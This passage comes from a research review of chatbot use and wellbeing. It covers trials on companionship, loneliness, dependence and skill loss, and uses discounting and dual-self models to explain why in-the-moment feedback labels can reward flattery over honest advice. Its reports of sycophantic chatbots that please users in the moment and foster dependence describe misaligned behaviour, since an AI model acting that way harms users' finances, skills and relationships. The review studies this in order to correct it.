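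Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. A developer who rewarded whatever left people feeling best after 20 minutes would have steered them from discussing problems to discussing hobbies, with no lasting benefit. Unlike in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the early advantage disappeared without becoming a disadvantage.

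At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said that they had followed the chatbot's advice. They had improved by 0.11 more on the wellbeing score than those who hadn't. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because people in the hobby group who followed the chatbot's suggestions had also improved more than the others in that group, by 0.17. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change their lives in general, or more inclined to tell researchers that things are going well.

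Group averages can hide harm to a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many participants moved above the clinical threshold on short tests for depression and anxiety. Around 6–8% of each group did, whatever they had discussed. The researchers had added a filter that replaced harmful advice before participants saw it. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

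The trial covered one conversation with one model. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. Giving the model personal information about the user raised wellbeing slightly at the follow-up, by 0.05, but it still gave no advantage over talking about hobbies.

### Four weeks of daily use

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

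People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, after adjusting for their initial scores. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence. If daily use caused these differences, a company that trained its model to increase session length would make its users lonelier.

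The trial can't establish that heavy use causes loneliness or social withdrawal, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and then spend more time with the chatbot. Denton and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that AI use can contribute to both outcomes, but it found only a correlation between them and heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. After controlling for daily use, Fang and colleagues found that loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could be responsible.

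The effects of voice and topic are better supported by random assignment, but they were small and hard to interpret. With time spent held constant, people who used the neutral voice were less lonely than text users by 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and those who used the engaging voice by 0.03. But the voices also changed how long people talked. Average daily use was 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 minutes with the engaging voice, so a person who talked for five minutes a day was above average in the text group but below average in the engaging-voice group. Comparing people with equal usage therefore compares somewhat different kinds of people and loses part of the benefit of randomisation.

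Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier than discussing topics they chose freely, by 0.03, but less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.06. The design that appears less harmful could therefore depend on which of these two plausible measures of harm researchers use, even within one trial.

### Companions

For people who use chatbots mainly for company, the evidence of benefit is strongest in the short term. De Freitas and colleagues reported a benefit in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. Denton and colleagues count this among the near-term gains. They also cite research in which chatbot companionship improved longer-term wellbeing for people who already had moderate social networks.

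*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) studied 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower wellbeing, with a coefficient of −0.48. The association was stronger among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Yet heavier use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, so the amount of use was a poor indicator of wellbeing.

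Zhang and colleagues surveyed people at one point in time. They found that people with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and tended to have lower wellbeing. Their analysis included social network size, but people can have many contacts and still be lonely. The results are therefore compatible with companion chatbots making people unhappy, unhappy people seeking out companion chatbots, or both.

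The label "companionship" is also ambiguous. Only 11.8% of the participants chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of those relationships may have been part of a story the user was enjoying.

The same research group surveyed users a second time in *Living with AI Companions* (2026). The study controlled for earlier wellbeing and found that people who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more to them spent less time with others in person, which in turn was linked to lower wellbeing. The estimated indirect effect was only about −0.02. Chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing were all measured in the second survey, so the order of events remains uncertain. People who feel low may withdraw from friends first and turn to a chatbot afterwards.

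According to Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества*, researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 users of Replika, a companion app, from the year before they started using it and the year after. Relative to control groups, the users' later posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The users also wrote more about their relationships.

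The control groups help rule out changes that affected everyone on Reddit. But in interviews, 18 users told the Aalto team that they had turned to the AI in periods of loneliness, bereavement or separation. Such experiences could lead people both to take an interest in Replika and to write darker posts. Public posts are also an imperfect measure of distress, since a person may become more willing to write about it without feeling worse.

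The short-term and long-term findings could all be correct. A companion might relieve loneliness each evening and still reduce the effort a person puts into friendships, as in the simulation by Adorno and colleagues. Confirming this would take a trial that randomly gave some people a companion and tracked participants' evening mood and friendships for many months.

### Learning and work

Users can also give high ratings to answers that don't help them learn. A student who asks for the solution to an equation may be delighted with a correct answer but unable to solve a similar equation in an exam. According to Denton and colleagues, two works from 2026 show that someone who uses AI to cover a gap in skill can feel competent without gaining real understanding: Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* and Liu and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent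 Performance*. Judging by the second title, people who use AI can also give up sooner and do worse without help.

Loss of skill is a clearer kind of divergence between engagement and wellbeing than a change in social satisfaction, because researchers can test skill directly by taking the assistant away. The loss matters less when the user doesn't need the skill. Someone who wants one letter translated loses little by not learning the language, but a trainee translator may lose a great deal.

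Experts could also lose skills. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues in which cancer specialists who used AI were more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. Other changes at work could contribute to such a decline, so it is hard to isolate AI's role without comparing these specialists to similar ones who didn't use it. Such a loss would be particularly worrying because doctors need expertise to notice when the AI is wrong.

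AI can also help people learn. Denton and colleagues note that tutoring systems improved learning before generative AI existed, and that newer systems can too when designers structure the help carefully. Right after a session, students might give a lower rating to a tutor that offers a hint and makes them finish the problem than to one that supplies the answer.

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI made no significant difference to how long people worked. The 14-day group reported feeling more competent and autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure, but only at the follow-up two weeks later. These self-reports do not establish that anyone's skills improved.

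### Agency, and changes in what people approve of

Denton and colleagues also worry that people who rely on AI for guidance will lose trust in their own judgment. In the same part of their map, they cite research in which adolescents who confided only in chatbots had a weaker sense of meaning and connection. It is hard to tell whether confiding only in chatbots caused this, because adolescents who already felt isolated might be more likely to do so.

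Luettgau and colleagues provide more direct evidence that people defer to chatbots. More than 60% of participants reported following advice even when the stakes were high, as judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advised action was. Overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed the advice, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery to following it more often. Deferring does not always mean losing agency, since a person who takes good advice after thinking it over is exercising her judgment.

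People may also overstate how much a chatbot influenced them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation, with real incentives, after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups. People can therefore think highly of an adviser without acting differently, at least when deciding on a donation after a single conversation.

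Repeated use may change how much users approve of a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no personal information, another had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a survey. Participants' ratings of how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated exposure and less because of personalisation. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions every day.

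Ibrahim and colleagues saw a similar trend over three weeks. People in both the sycophantic and neutral groups came to feel more understood by their chatbot, although it stored nothing from earlier conversations, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. The other session ratings stayed flat or declined slightly. The same user might therefore rate the same reply differently in the first week and the third, so a preference label may also depend on when the developer collects it.

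## Hyperbolic discounting and the timing of the judgement

People may also judge a reply differently depending on how soon they will receive it. A woman may decide on Monday that she wants honest criticism of her business plan on Friday, but prefer praise when Friday comes. Economists and psychologists describe such changes of mind with discount curves, which show how the present value of a reward falls as the wait for it gets longer.

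### Three discount curves

The standard curve in economics is exponential. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor:

V = A × δ^D

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, like the γ of reinforcement learning. Suppose δ is 0.5 per day. A reward of 6 today is then worth 6, while a reward of 10 tomorrow is worth 5. Ten days earlier, both were worth about a thousandth as much, so the smaller reward was already worth more. Someone who discounts exponentially never changes her mind just because time has passed.

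The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. With k at 1 per day, a reward of 6 now beats a reward of 10 tomorrow, which is worth 10/2, or 5. Ten days earlier, the smaller reward was worth 6/11, or 0.55, and the larger one 10/12, or 0.83. The person therefore planned to wait for the larger reward, then changed her mind half a day before the smaller one arrived. The extra day of waiting doubles the divisor when the smaller reward is immediate, but ten days ahead it only raises the divisor from 11 to 12.

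The quasi-hyperbolic curve treats the present as a special case:

V = A if the reward is immediate, and V = β × δ^D × A if it comes later

A β below 1 represents present bias. This β is unrelated to the one that sets the penalty in policy training. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, a reward of 6 today is worth 6 and a reward of 10 tomorrow is worth 5, so a person choosing today prefers the smaller reward. Ten days earlier, the same two rewards are worth 3 and 5, so the person prefers the larger one. David Laibson introduced this curve as a model of impulsiveness in the 1990s. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) argues that most behavioural economists adopted it because it is mathematically easier to work with, not because it fits people's experience better.

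Ainslie, who had applied hyperbolic curves to impulsiveness in the 1970s, reviews experiments in which people and pigeons switched to the smaller reward as it came near. He also describes people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. The hyperbolic curve can explain this switch, but the quasi-hyperbolic curve can't, because neither reward was immediate and so β reduced both equally.

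### Naive and sophisticated agents

According to Ainslie, the economist Robert Strotz was the first to argue, in 1956, that people have to plan around their own predictable changes of mind. Whether they manage to do so depends on whether they foresee those changes. In 1999, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin compared naive people, who expect to keep their present preferences, with sophisticated people, who correctly predict that their preferences will change.

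*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference between naive and sophisticated people with the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 at the next step, and the benefits of exercise are worth 30 at the step after that. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than staying at home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers not to go. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees that she wouldn't exercise and doesn't join.

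A sophisticated person can sometimes do better by committing herself, or restricting her later choices in advance. Ainslie's examples include shoppers who buy tempting products in small packages even though large ones are better value, and students who set themselves deadlines for term papers. In one of his experiments, animals pecked a key to avoid a later choice between a small immediate portion of food and a larger delayed one.

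A user can commit herself to hearing honest feedback by giving a chat assistant a standing instruction to check her figures before praising any plan. A naive user would see no need for this, since she expects to want honesty when the time comes. The commitment is also weak if the user can delete the instruction as soon as she wants praise.

### Labels given in the moment and a day ahead

Suppose reply A praises the woman's craft-box plan and gives her 5 units of benefit now and −6 later, when she loses money. Reply B shows her the arithmetic and gives her 1 unit now and nothing later. Without discounting, A is worth −1 and B is worth 1. The woman's β is 0.6 and her δ is 1.

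| When she compares the replies | Reply A | Reply B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the moment | 5 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.4 | 1 | A preferred |
| A day ahead | 0.6 × (5 − 6) = −0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | B preferred |

When she judges in the moment, her present bias discounts the later harm but not the immediate pleasure. When she judges a day ahead, both are in the future, so the bias discounts them equally and she prefers B.

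If many people like her gave labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model, about 60% of the labels given in the moment would favour A, compared with 23% of those given a day ahead. Reward models fitted to the two sets would each predict their own labels correctly, but the first would score A 0.4 above B and the second would score A 1.2 below B.

Training on whole conversations and raising the discount factor γ does not correct present bias, because the bias has already distorted each reply's score before γ is applied. Suppose the reward model scores each reply in a conversation of ten. With γ at 0.5, ten replies like A earn a total of 2.8 and ten like B earn 2.0. With γ at 1, the totals are 14 and 10. Raising γ has increased A's lead from 0.8 to 4, even though ten replies like A leave the user 10 units worse off. Raising γ would help if someone recorded the loss as a separate reward when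 it happened. Reply A would then be worth 5 − 6γ, which is less than B's 1 once γ exceeds two-thirds.

The developer also can't remove the bias from the finished score, even knowing that β is exactly 0.6. A score of 1.4 could come from a reply that gives 5 now and −6 later, or from a harmless reply that gives 1.4 now and nothing later. Skalse and Abate prove a similar general result for sequences of decisions. If an agent doesn't discount exponentially, then even with unlimited data, different reward functions can explain its behaviour equally well but imply different best choices for a patient agent.

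Labels from two times contain more information. If A scores 0.4 higher than B when judged in the moment and 1.2 lower when judged a day in advance, and β is 0.6, then A must give 4 more units of value than B immediately and 6 fewer later. But the developer needs to know β to calculate this, and can't work it out from these two differences in score alone.

How far ahead the user has to judge depends on which discount curve describes her. With the quasi-hyperbolic curve, any time before the reply arrives is early enough. With the hyperbolic curve, if k is 1 per day and the loss arrives one day after the reply, she prefers B only if asked more than a day before the reply. If the loss arrives a year after the reply, she would have to judge almost two years ahead. Even a much more patient person, with k at 0.01 per day, would have to judge 630 days ahead.

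Asking in advance is also difficult in practice, because a user who reads the praise in order to judge it gets the pleasure immediately. The developer would have to ask her which kind of reply she wants without showing her the text. Developers currently collect feedback at the time of the interaction instead, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out.

### Working back from choices to preferences

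Another approach is to model the bias without changing when the judgement is made. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Most such methods assume that people choose well apart from random errors, but *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs.

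In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. Another branch was closer to where she started, so if she had simply wanted a donut, she would probably have gone there. Her route suggests that she preferred the café and gave in to temptation. Beth avoids the donut shop by taking a longer route to the café, as a sophisticated agent would. Each place in the model has an immediate and a delayed value, as options do in dual-value models of self-control.

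Evans and colleagues then gave their model three trips by one agent, two of which ended at a donut shop. It put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts. When 50 people saw the same trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, although the margin of error includes an even split.

The inference relies on evidence of what a person set out to do as well as what she finally chose. A preference label records only the final choice, so developers can see that a user picked the praise but not what she had set out to find. They might find some evidence of that in her settings, if she had asked there for blunt advice and later gave a thumbs-up to flattery.

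*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from her biases. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. Many such pairs produce the same behaviour. A woman who always picks the flattering reply might want flattery and choose perfectly, want honesty but be present-biased, or hate flattery and consistently choose whatever she hates most. Each explanation predicts every choice she makes, so observing more choices would not show which is correct.

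Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations won't rule out the strange ones, because some of those are among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's values and biases takes a long description, while "she wants nothing and just acts this way" needs little more than a description of her behaviour. The explanation with all her wants reversed is about as simple as the realistic one. They conclude that the analyst has to add normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation can't supply. Treating Monday's wish for criticism as more authoritative than Friday's wish for praise is one such assumption. It may well be reasonable when the woman's savings are at risk, and less so if she only wants a pleasant evening.

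### Adding assumptions, experiments and weights

Later researchers have looked for assumptions weak enough to be believable but strong enough to be useful. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated agent plans, including its biases. They assumed either that they knew the agent's goals in some tasks or that the agent planned fairly well. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned so imprecisely that the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

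Assuming a particular bias is also risky. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Present bias is also hard to measure from ordinary choices. Someone with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 values tomorrow's reward at 60% of today's, and so does someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.6. The second person is impatient but never reverses her preferences. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) finds that, for sophisticated agents, choice data can give a precise estimate of β × δ but usually not of either factor separately.

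Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people willing to restrict their future choices. For a chat assistant, the standing instruction to check the figures first would be an example. Such evidence would not identify naive users, who see no reason to commit themselves and may need the correction most.

Researchers can also experiment on the user instead of only observing her. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider biases in how people perceive outcomes, which differ from present bias but raise the same problem. Suppose that a user mistakes half of her failures for successes, and that some advice works 40% of the time. She will think it works 70% of the time and behave exactly like an unbiased user whose advice works 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the two users' actions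 can't tell them apart.

Making an option that the user trusts fail many times in a row can reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. This test may not detect biases that don't depend on the user's beliefs. Using it on real people would also mean deliberately giving them bad results.

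In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate how likely each label was to reflect a cognitive bias, then gave suspect labels less weight when training the reward model. In their main test, simulated labels favoured a biased answer over the correct one by three to one. The policy gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, less than 2% after training with equally weighted labels, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted weights.

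When the judge recognised a type of bias more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with weighting all labels equally. When its verdicts were close to guesses, the gain was at most one point. The questions also had correct answers, whereas a judge assessing a reply about leaving a job would have to decide whether the user's wish for encouragement was a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. Reducing the weight of biased labels also helps only if there are some unbiased labels to learn from.

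### Ignorance and impatience

The comparison with discounting fails when the user doesn't know what will follow. Suppose another woman has no present bias but believes the praise has a 60% chance of leaving her 6 units worse off, when the loss is certain. She values reply A at 5 − 0.6 × 6, or 1.4, as the impatient woman did. Both women give the same label for different reasons, so different changes would alter their choices.

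| | Impatient woman | Misinformed woman |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in the moment | A (1.4 against 1) | A (1.4 against 1) |
| Judges a day ahead | B (−0.6 against 0.6) | A (1.4 against 1) |
| Judges in the moment, told that the loss is certain | A (1.4 against 1) | B (−1 against 1) |

Asking for the judgement earlier helps only the impatient woman, and only the misinformed woman benefits from being told the consequences. Hindsight ratings, which people give after seeing the results of the advice, address a lack of information. Many real users are probably both impatient and misinformed, so a developer might need to change both when users are asked and what they are told.

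Mistaking ignorance for impatience can also lead to absurd conclusions about what someone wants. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. She misjudged how long the work would take, but an analyst who assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. Participants in a second experiment by Evans and colleagues seemed aware of such alternatives. When they knew nothing about the agent's tastes or knowledge, they attributed its route to false beliefs or plain preference more often than to temptation.

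Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this problem is general. An analyst who sees only a person's choices can't recover her wants, patience and beliefs together, because the data can't determine that many unknowns. Economists often get around this by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate. That is a poor assumption about people who ask a chat assistant for advice, since many ask because they don't know what will happen. The alternative is to study cases where the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed the players wanted to win and could therefore infer what they believed about their serves. When a user asks about a personal problem, the user's goal is often as uncertain as their beliefs.

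Discounting also explains less when the rater judges on someone else's behalf. A contractor who compares the two replies to the craft-box plan neither enjoys the praise nor bears the financial loss, so her own present bias gives her no obvious reason to choose A. If she chooses it, it is more likely out of kindness or by mistake.

Contractors can still be short-sighted in another way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopia among the biases that could affect raters, and Horter and colleagues suggest that annotators may neglect long-term consequences because they rely on quick rules of thumb. A contractor who does this is saving effort rather than giving in to temptation, so paying her to spend longer on each comparison might help, but asking for her judgement a day earlier probably wouldn't.

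## Two selves and two values in models of self-control

A discount curve can describe a woman who wants criticism on Monday and praise on Friday, but it does not capture any conflict she feels on Friday, because if she simply preferred praise by then, she could ask for it without a struggle. Some economists have modelled this conflict by dividing the person into a short-sighted and a far-sighted decision maker. Many psychologists instead assume a single decision maker who weights and adds each option's immediate and delayed values. A developer could similarly build a reward model with one output for immediate approval and another for later benefit.

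### The planner and the doer

Shefrin and Thaler's 1978 working paper *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, which preceded their better-known 1981 article, opens with the puzzle of why Christmas clubs were popular. These savings schemes paid no interest for many years, so an ordinary savings account looked like a better deal. The clubs' popularity made sense only if people wanted protection from their own spending.

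Strotz had already explained that people may bind themselves when they expect their preferences to change. Shefrin and Thaler thought that a change of preference was not reason enough to do so. A man who shops at three in the afternoon may want fish for dinner then, but always want meat by dinner time. The change alone gives him no reason to buy fish. Another man orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. He has a good reason to phone in his order at three, because he regards his hungry choices as mistakes. Similarly, the woman's wish for criticism on Monday should take priority over her wish for praise on Friday only if she sees her Friday self as biased.

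In Shefrin and Thaler's model, a person consists of one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against a lifetime's income and spend it all. The planner cares about every doer's enjoyment but can influence spending only indirectly, by imposing rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or by making the doers feel guilty about spending. Guilt also reduces their enjoyment of what they do spend.

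In an invented example, someone has $100 to last two days, and spending *c* dollars in a day gives √*c* units of enjoyment. With no restraint, the first day's doer spends everything, and the two days yield 10 units in total. A rule that releases $50 a day yields 14.1. If the planner can use only guilt, which takes away a fixed amount of enjoyment per dollar, the most it can achieve is 11.2, which is better than no restraint but much worse than the rule. The first doer then spends $20 and enjoys it half as much as usual, and the second spends the remaining $80 without guilt.

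The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize in economics, says that self-control problems prevent people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work out what those plans are.

Shefrin and Thaler compared the planner to a bank owner who hires someone to approve loans. If the owner judged applicants herself, she might use both a credit-scoring formula and interviews. An equally skilled employee doesn't keep the profits, so she might have the employee rely on the formula alone, or use judgment only in borderline cases. She could also tie the employee's pay to results. Shefrin and Thaler noted that organisations whose output is hard to measure, such as armies, have to depend more on rules. A company that trains a chat assistant is in a similar position if it can't measure how its users' lives go. It may have to require the assistant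 to check a user's figures before praising her financial plan, because the company has no record of what happened to her savings.

### A price for resisting temptation

Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, made the cost of self-control more precise. Their model has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, who all agree about how enjoyable the present is. The short-run selves ignore the future. In each period, the long-run self can change the current short-run self's preferences, at a cost to both, before the short-run self acts. In the simplest version,

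cost of self-control = κ × (greatest immediate enjoyment available − immediate enjoyment chosen)

where κ measures how hard it is to resist. Suppose again that praise gives the woman with the craft-box plan 5 units now and −6 later, while the arithmetic gives her 1 unit now and nothing later. Let κ be two-thirds. Choosing the arithmetic means giving up 4 units of immediate enjoyment, so it costs her 2.67 units of self-control and leaves her with −1.67. Praise leaves her with −1, because she has nothing to resist. She chooses praise, although the arithmetic would be better by 2 units if self-control were free.

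The greatest enjoyment available is the same whatever she chooses, so only the remaining terms affect her choice:

(1 + κ) × enjoyment now + benefit later

Two selves with a proportional cost therefore choose like one person who gives extra weight to the present. Dividing the expression by 1 + κ gives quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/(1 + κ). Here β is 0.6, the same present bias that produced this choice earlier. Fudenberg and Levine point out this equivalence for decisions about unexpected money.

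With discounting alone, a tempting option that a person would reject does her no harm, but in Fudenberg and Levine's model it does, because rejecting it takes effort. If a standing instruction had ruled out praise, the woman would have received the arithmetic without any effort of self-control and ended up with 1 unit.

Fudenberg and Levine use a bank and a nightclub to illustrate the value of planning away from temptation. A consumer decides at the bank how much cash to carry. There is nothing to buy there, so she can follow her long-run plan without exerting self-control, and she later spends all the cash at the nightclub. If she unexpectedly wins a little money there, she spends that too, but she saves part of a large win. Choosing an assistant's settings is like deciding at the bank, while asking it about a cherished plan is more like being in the nightclub.

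Other experiments had found that people resist temptation less well when their minds are busy with something else, so Fudenberg and Levine let the cost rise faster than the enjoyment given up. The result is no longer a simple weighted sum. In the invented menu below, the cost is 0.2 times the square of the enjoyment given up.

| Option | Now | Later | Total without cake on the menu | Total with cake on the menu |
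|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Sandwich | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Cake | 6 | −5 | – | 1 |

The diner picks the salad over the sandwich when there is no cake, but she picks the sandwich when there is cake because holding out for the salad has become too hard. Fixed weights on "now" and "later" can't reproduce this switch because they always rank the salad and the sandwich in the same order.

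### Turning two values into a choice

Research on food choice usually starts from the simpler sum:

value = w₁ × taste + w₂ × health

The weights w₁ and w₂ are how much each quality matters to the person at that moment. In *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice*, Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues (2017) combine a sum of this kind with a model of how the brain decides. In this model, signals about value are noisy, so the brain adds them up over time and chooses an option once the total reaches a threshold.

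Suppose that a sundae is 2 points tastier than an apple and 3 points less healthy. With weights of 0.05 on taste and 0.02 on health, the sundae's value is higher by 0.05 × 2 − 0.02 × 3, or 0.04. These weights are among those in simulations by Hutcherson and Tusche (2022), in *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*. At each step the running total moves by 0.04 toward the sundae, plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the thresholds lie at 10 for the sundae and −10 for the apple, a standard approximation gives

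P(sundae) = σ(2 × 10 × 0.04 / 1²) = σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69

The average decision takes about 95 steps. Halving the threshold cuts this to 25 steps, but the person then picks the sundae only 60% of the time, because noise has more influence on a hasty choice. Swapping the two weights makes her pick the apple 90% of the time.

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a score difference of 0.8. In the accumulation model, then, a reward model's score difference combines the judge's difference in value with her caution and her noise. A judge who saw twice the difference in value but used half the threshold would also choose the sundae 69% of the time, in about 24 steps. A preference label doesn't record response time, so it can't distinguish a careful judge with a mild preference from a hasty judge with a strong one. Developers could try to recover some of this information from how long judges take,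 although a slow judgement may only mean that the reply was long.

### Brain evidence for one system or two

If people contained two selves, one might expect to find them in different parts of the brain. In 2004 McClure's group scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, with delays of up to six weeks. Limbic areas associated with reward were more active when one of the options was available that day. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas, associated with deliberation, were active in every kind of choice. When people turned down money available that day for a larger sum later, the deliberative areas were more active than the limbic ones. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the findings to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with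 delays of minutes.

But people usually value a reward more when they can have it immediately, so a brain area that responded to value in general would also be more active when an immediate reward was on offer. Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, separated the two possibilities by keeping the immediate sum fixed and varying the size and delay of a later one. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex, which McClure's group had linked to immediate rewards, followed how much each participant valued the delayed money. This is hard to explain if those areas belong to a self that ignores the future.

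In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) studied how much weight 37 dieters gave to taste and health. Each dieter rated 50 foods for taste and health separately, then chose between each food and one they had rated neutral on both. The researchers carried out one of the choices, so the decisions were real. They classed 19 dieters as self-controllers, who turned down most foods they liked but considered unhealthy, and the other 18 as people who chose by taste alone.

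In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) tracked how much the dieter wanted the food. It reflected both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others. This supports the idea of a single value signal with several inputs. However, Hare and colleagues had sorted people by whether health affected their choices, so any area that tracks what people want to eat should show the same difference between the groups.

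Another region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), was more active when dieters resisted tempting foods than when they gave in. Its activity did not vary with the health ratings, so it did not seem to represent a competing long-term value. Hare and colleagues concluded that the dlPFC helps incorporate health into the vmPFC's signal. However, they found that the two regions were linked during the task only through a third region, and a correlation between active regions can't show which one influenced the other.

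Hutcherson and Tusche proposed that activity in the back part of the dlPFC reflects how much evidence the brain has to accumulate before deciding. When taste has more weight than health, people tend to choose the healthy food only when the options are close in value. Close decisions take more accumulation, so healthy choices should produce more activity than unhealthy ones. The reverse should hold when health has more weight. If the dlPFC instead suppresses temptation, telling people to concentrate on health should make the region more active when they choose healthy food.

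To test this, Hutcherson and Tusche reanalysed scans of 113 people making food choices. When participants chose naturally, their estimated weight on taste was about twelve times their weight on health, and healthy choices produced more activity (*d* = 0.24). When told to focus on health, they gave it more weight than taste and the difference disappeared, with a slight trend toward more activity for unhealthy choices. Similarly, when people divided money with a stranger, generous choices produced more activity than selfish ones unless the researchers asked participants to think about ethics or the other person's feelings.

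These results make prefrontal activity poor evidence that someone is suppressing an impulse, but self-control may still have a dedicated brain mechanism. Hutcherson and Tusche limit their conclusion to the back part of the dlPFC and suspect that an area further forward does adjust the weights. Their model also predicted a strong difference in activity when one food was both tastier and healthier, but the scans showed almost none.

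Berkman and colleagues go further and argue that "there is nothing unique about self-control." On their view, a dieter who chooses salad over a burger is making an ordinary choice in which the salad had the higher total value. She might have resisted an urge, but she might also have noticed the tasty tomatoes, thought about what her friends would say, or picked a restaurant that serves only healthy food. She could feel torn because her attention shifts between the options. They treat the effort she feels as one more thing that lowers an option's value.

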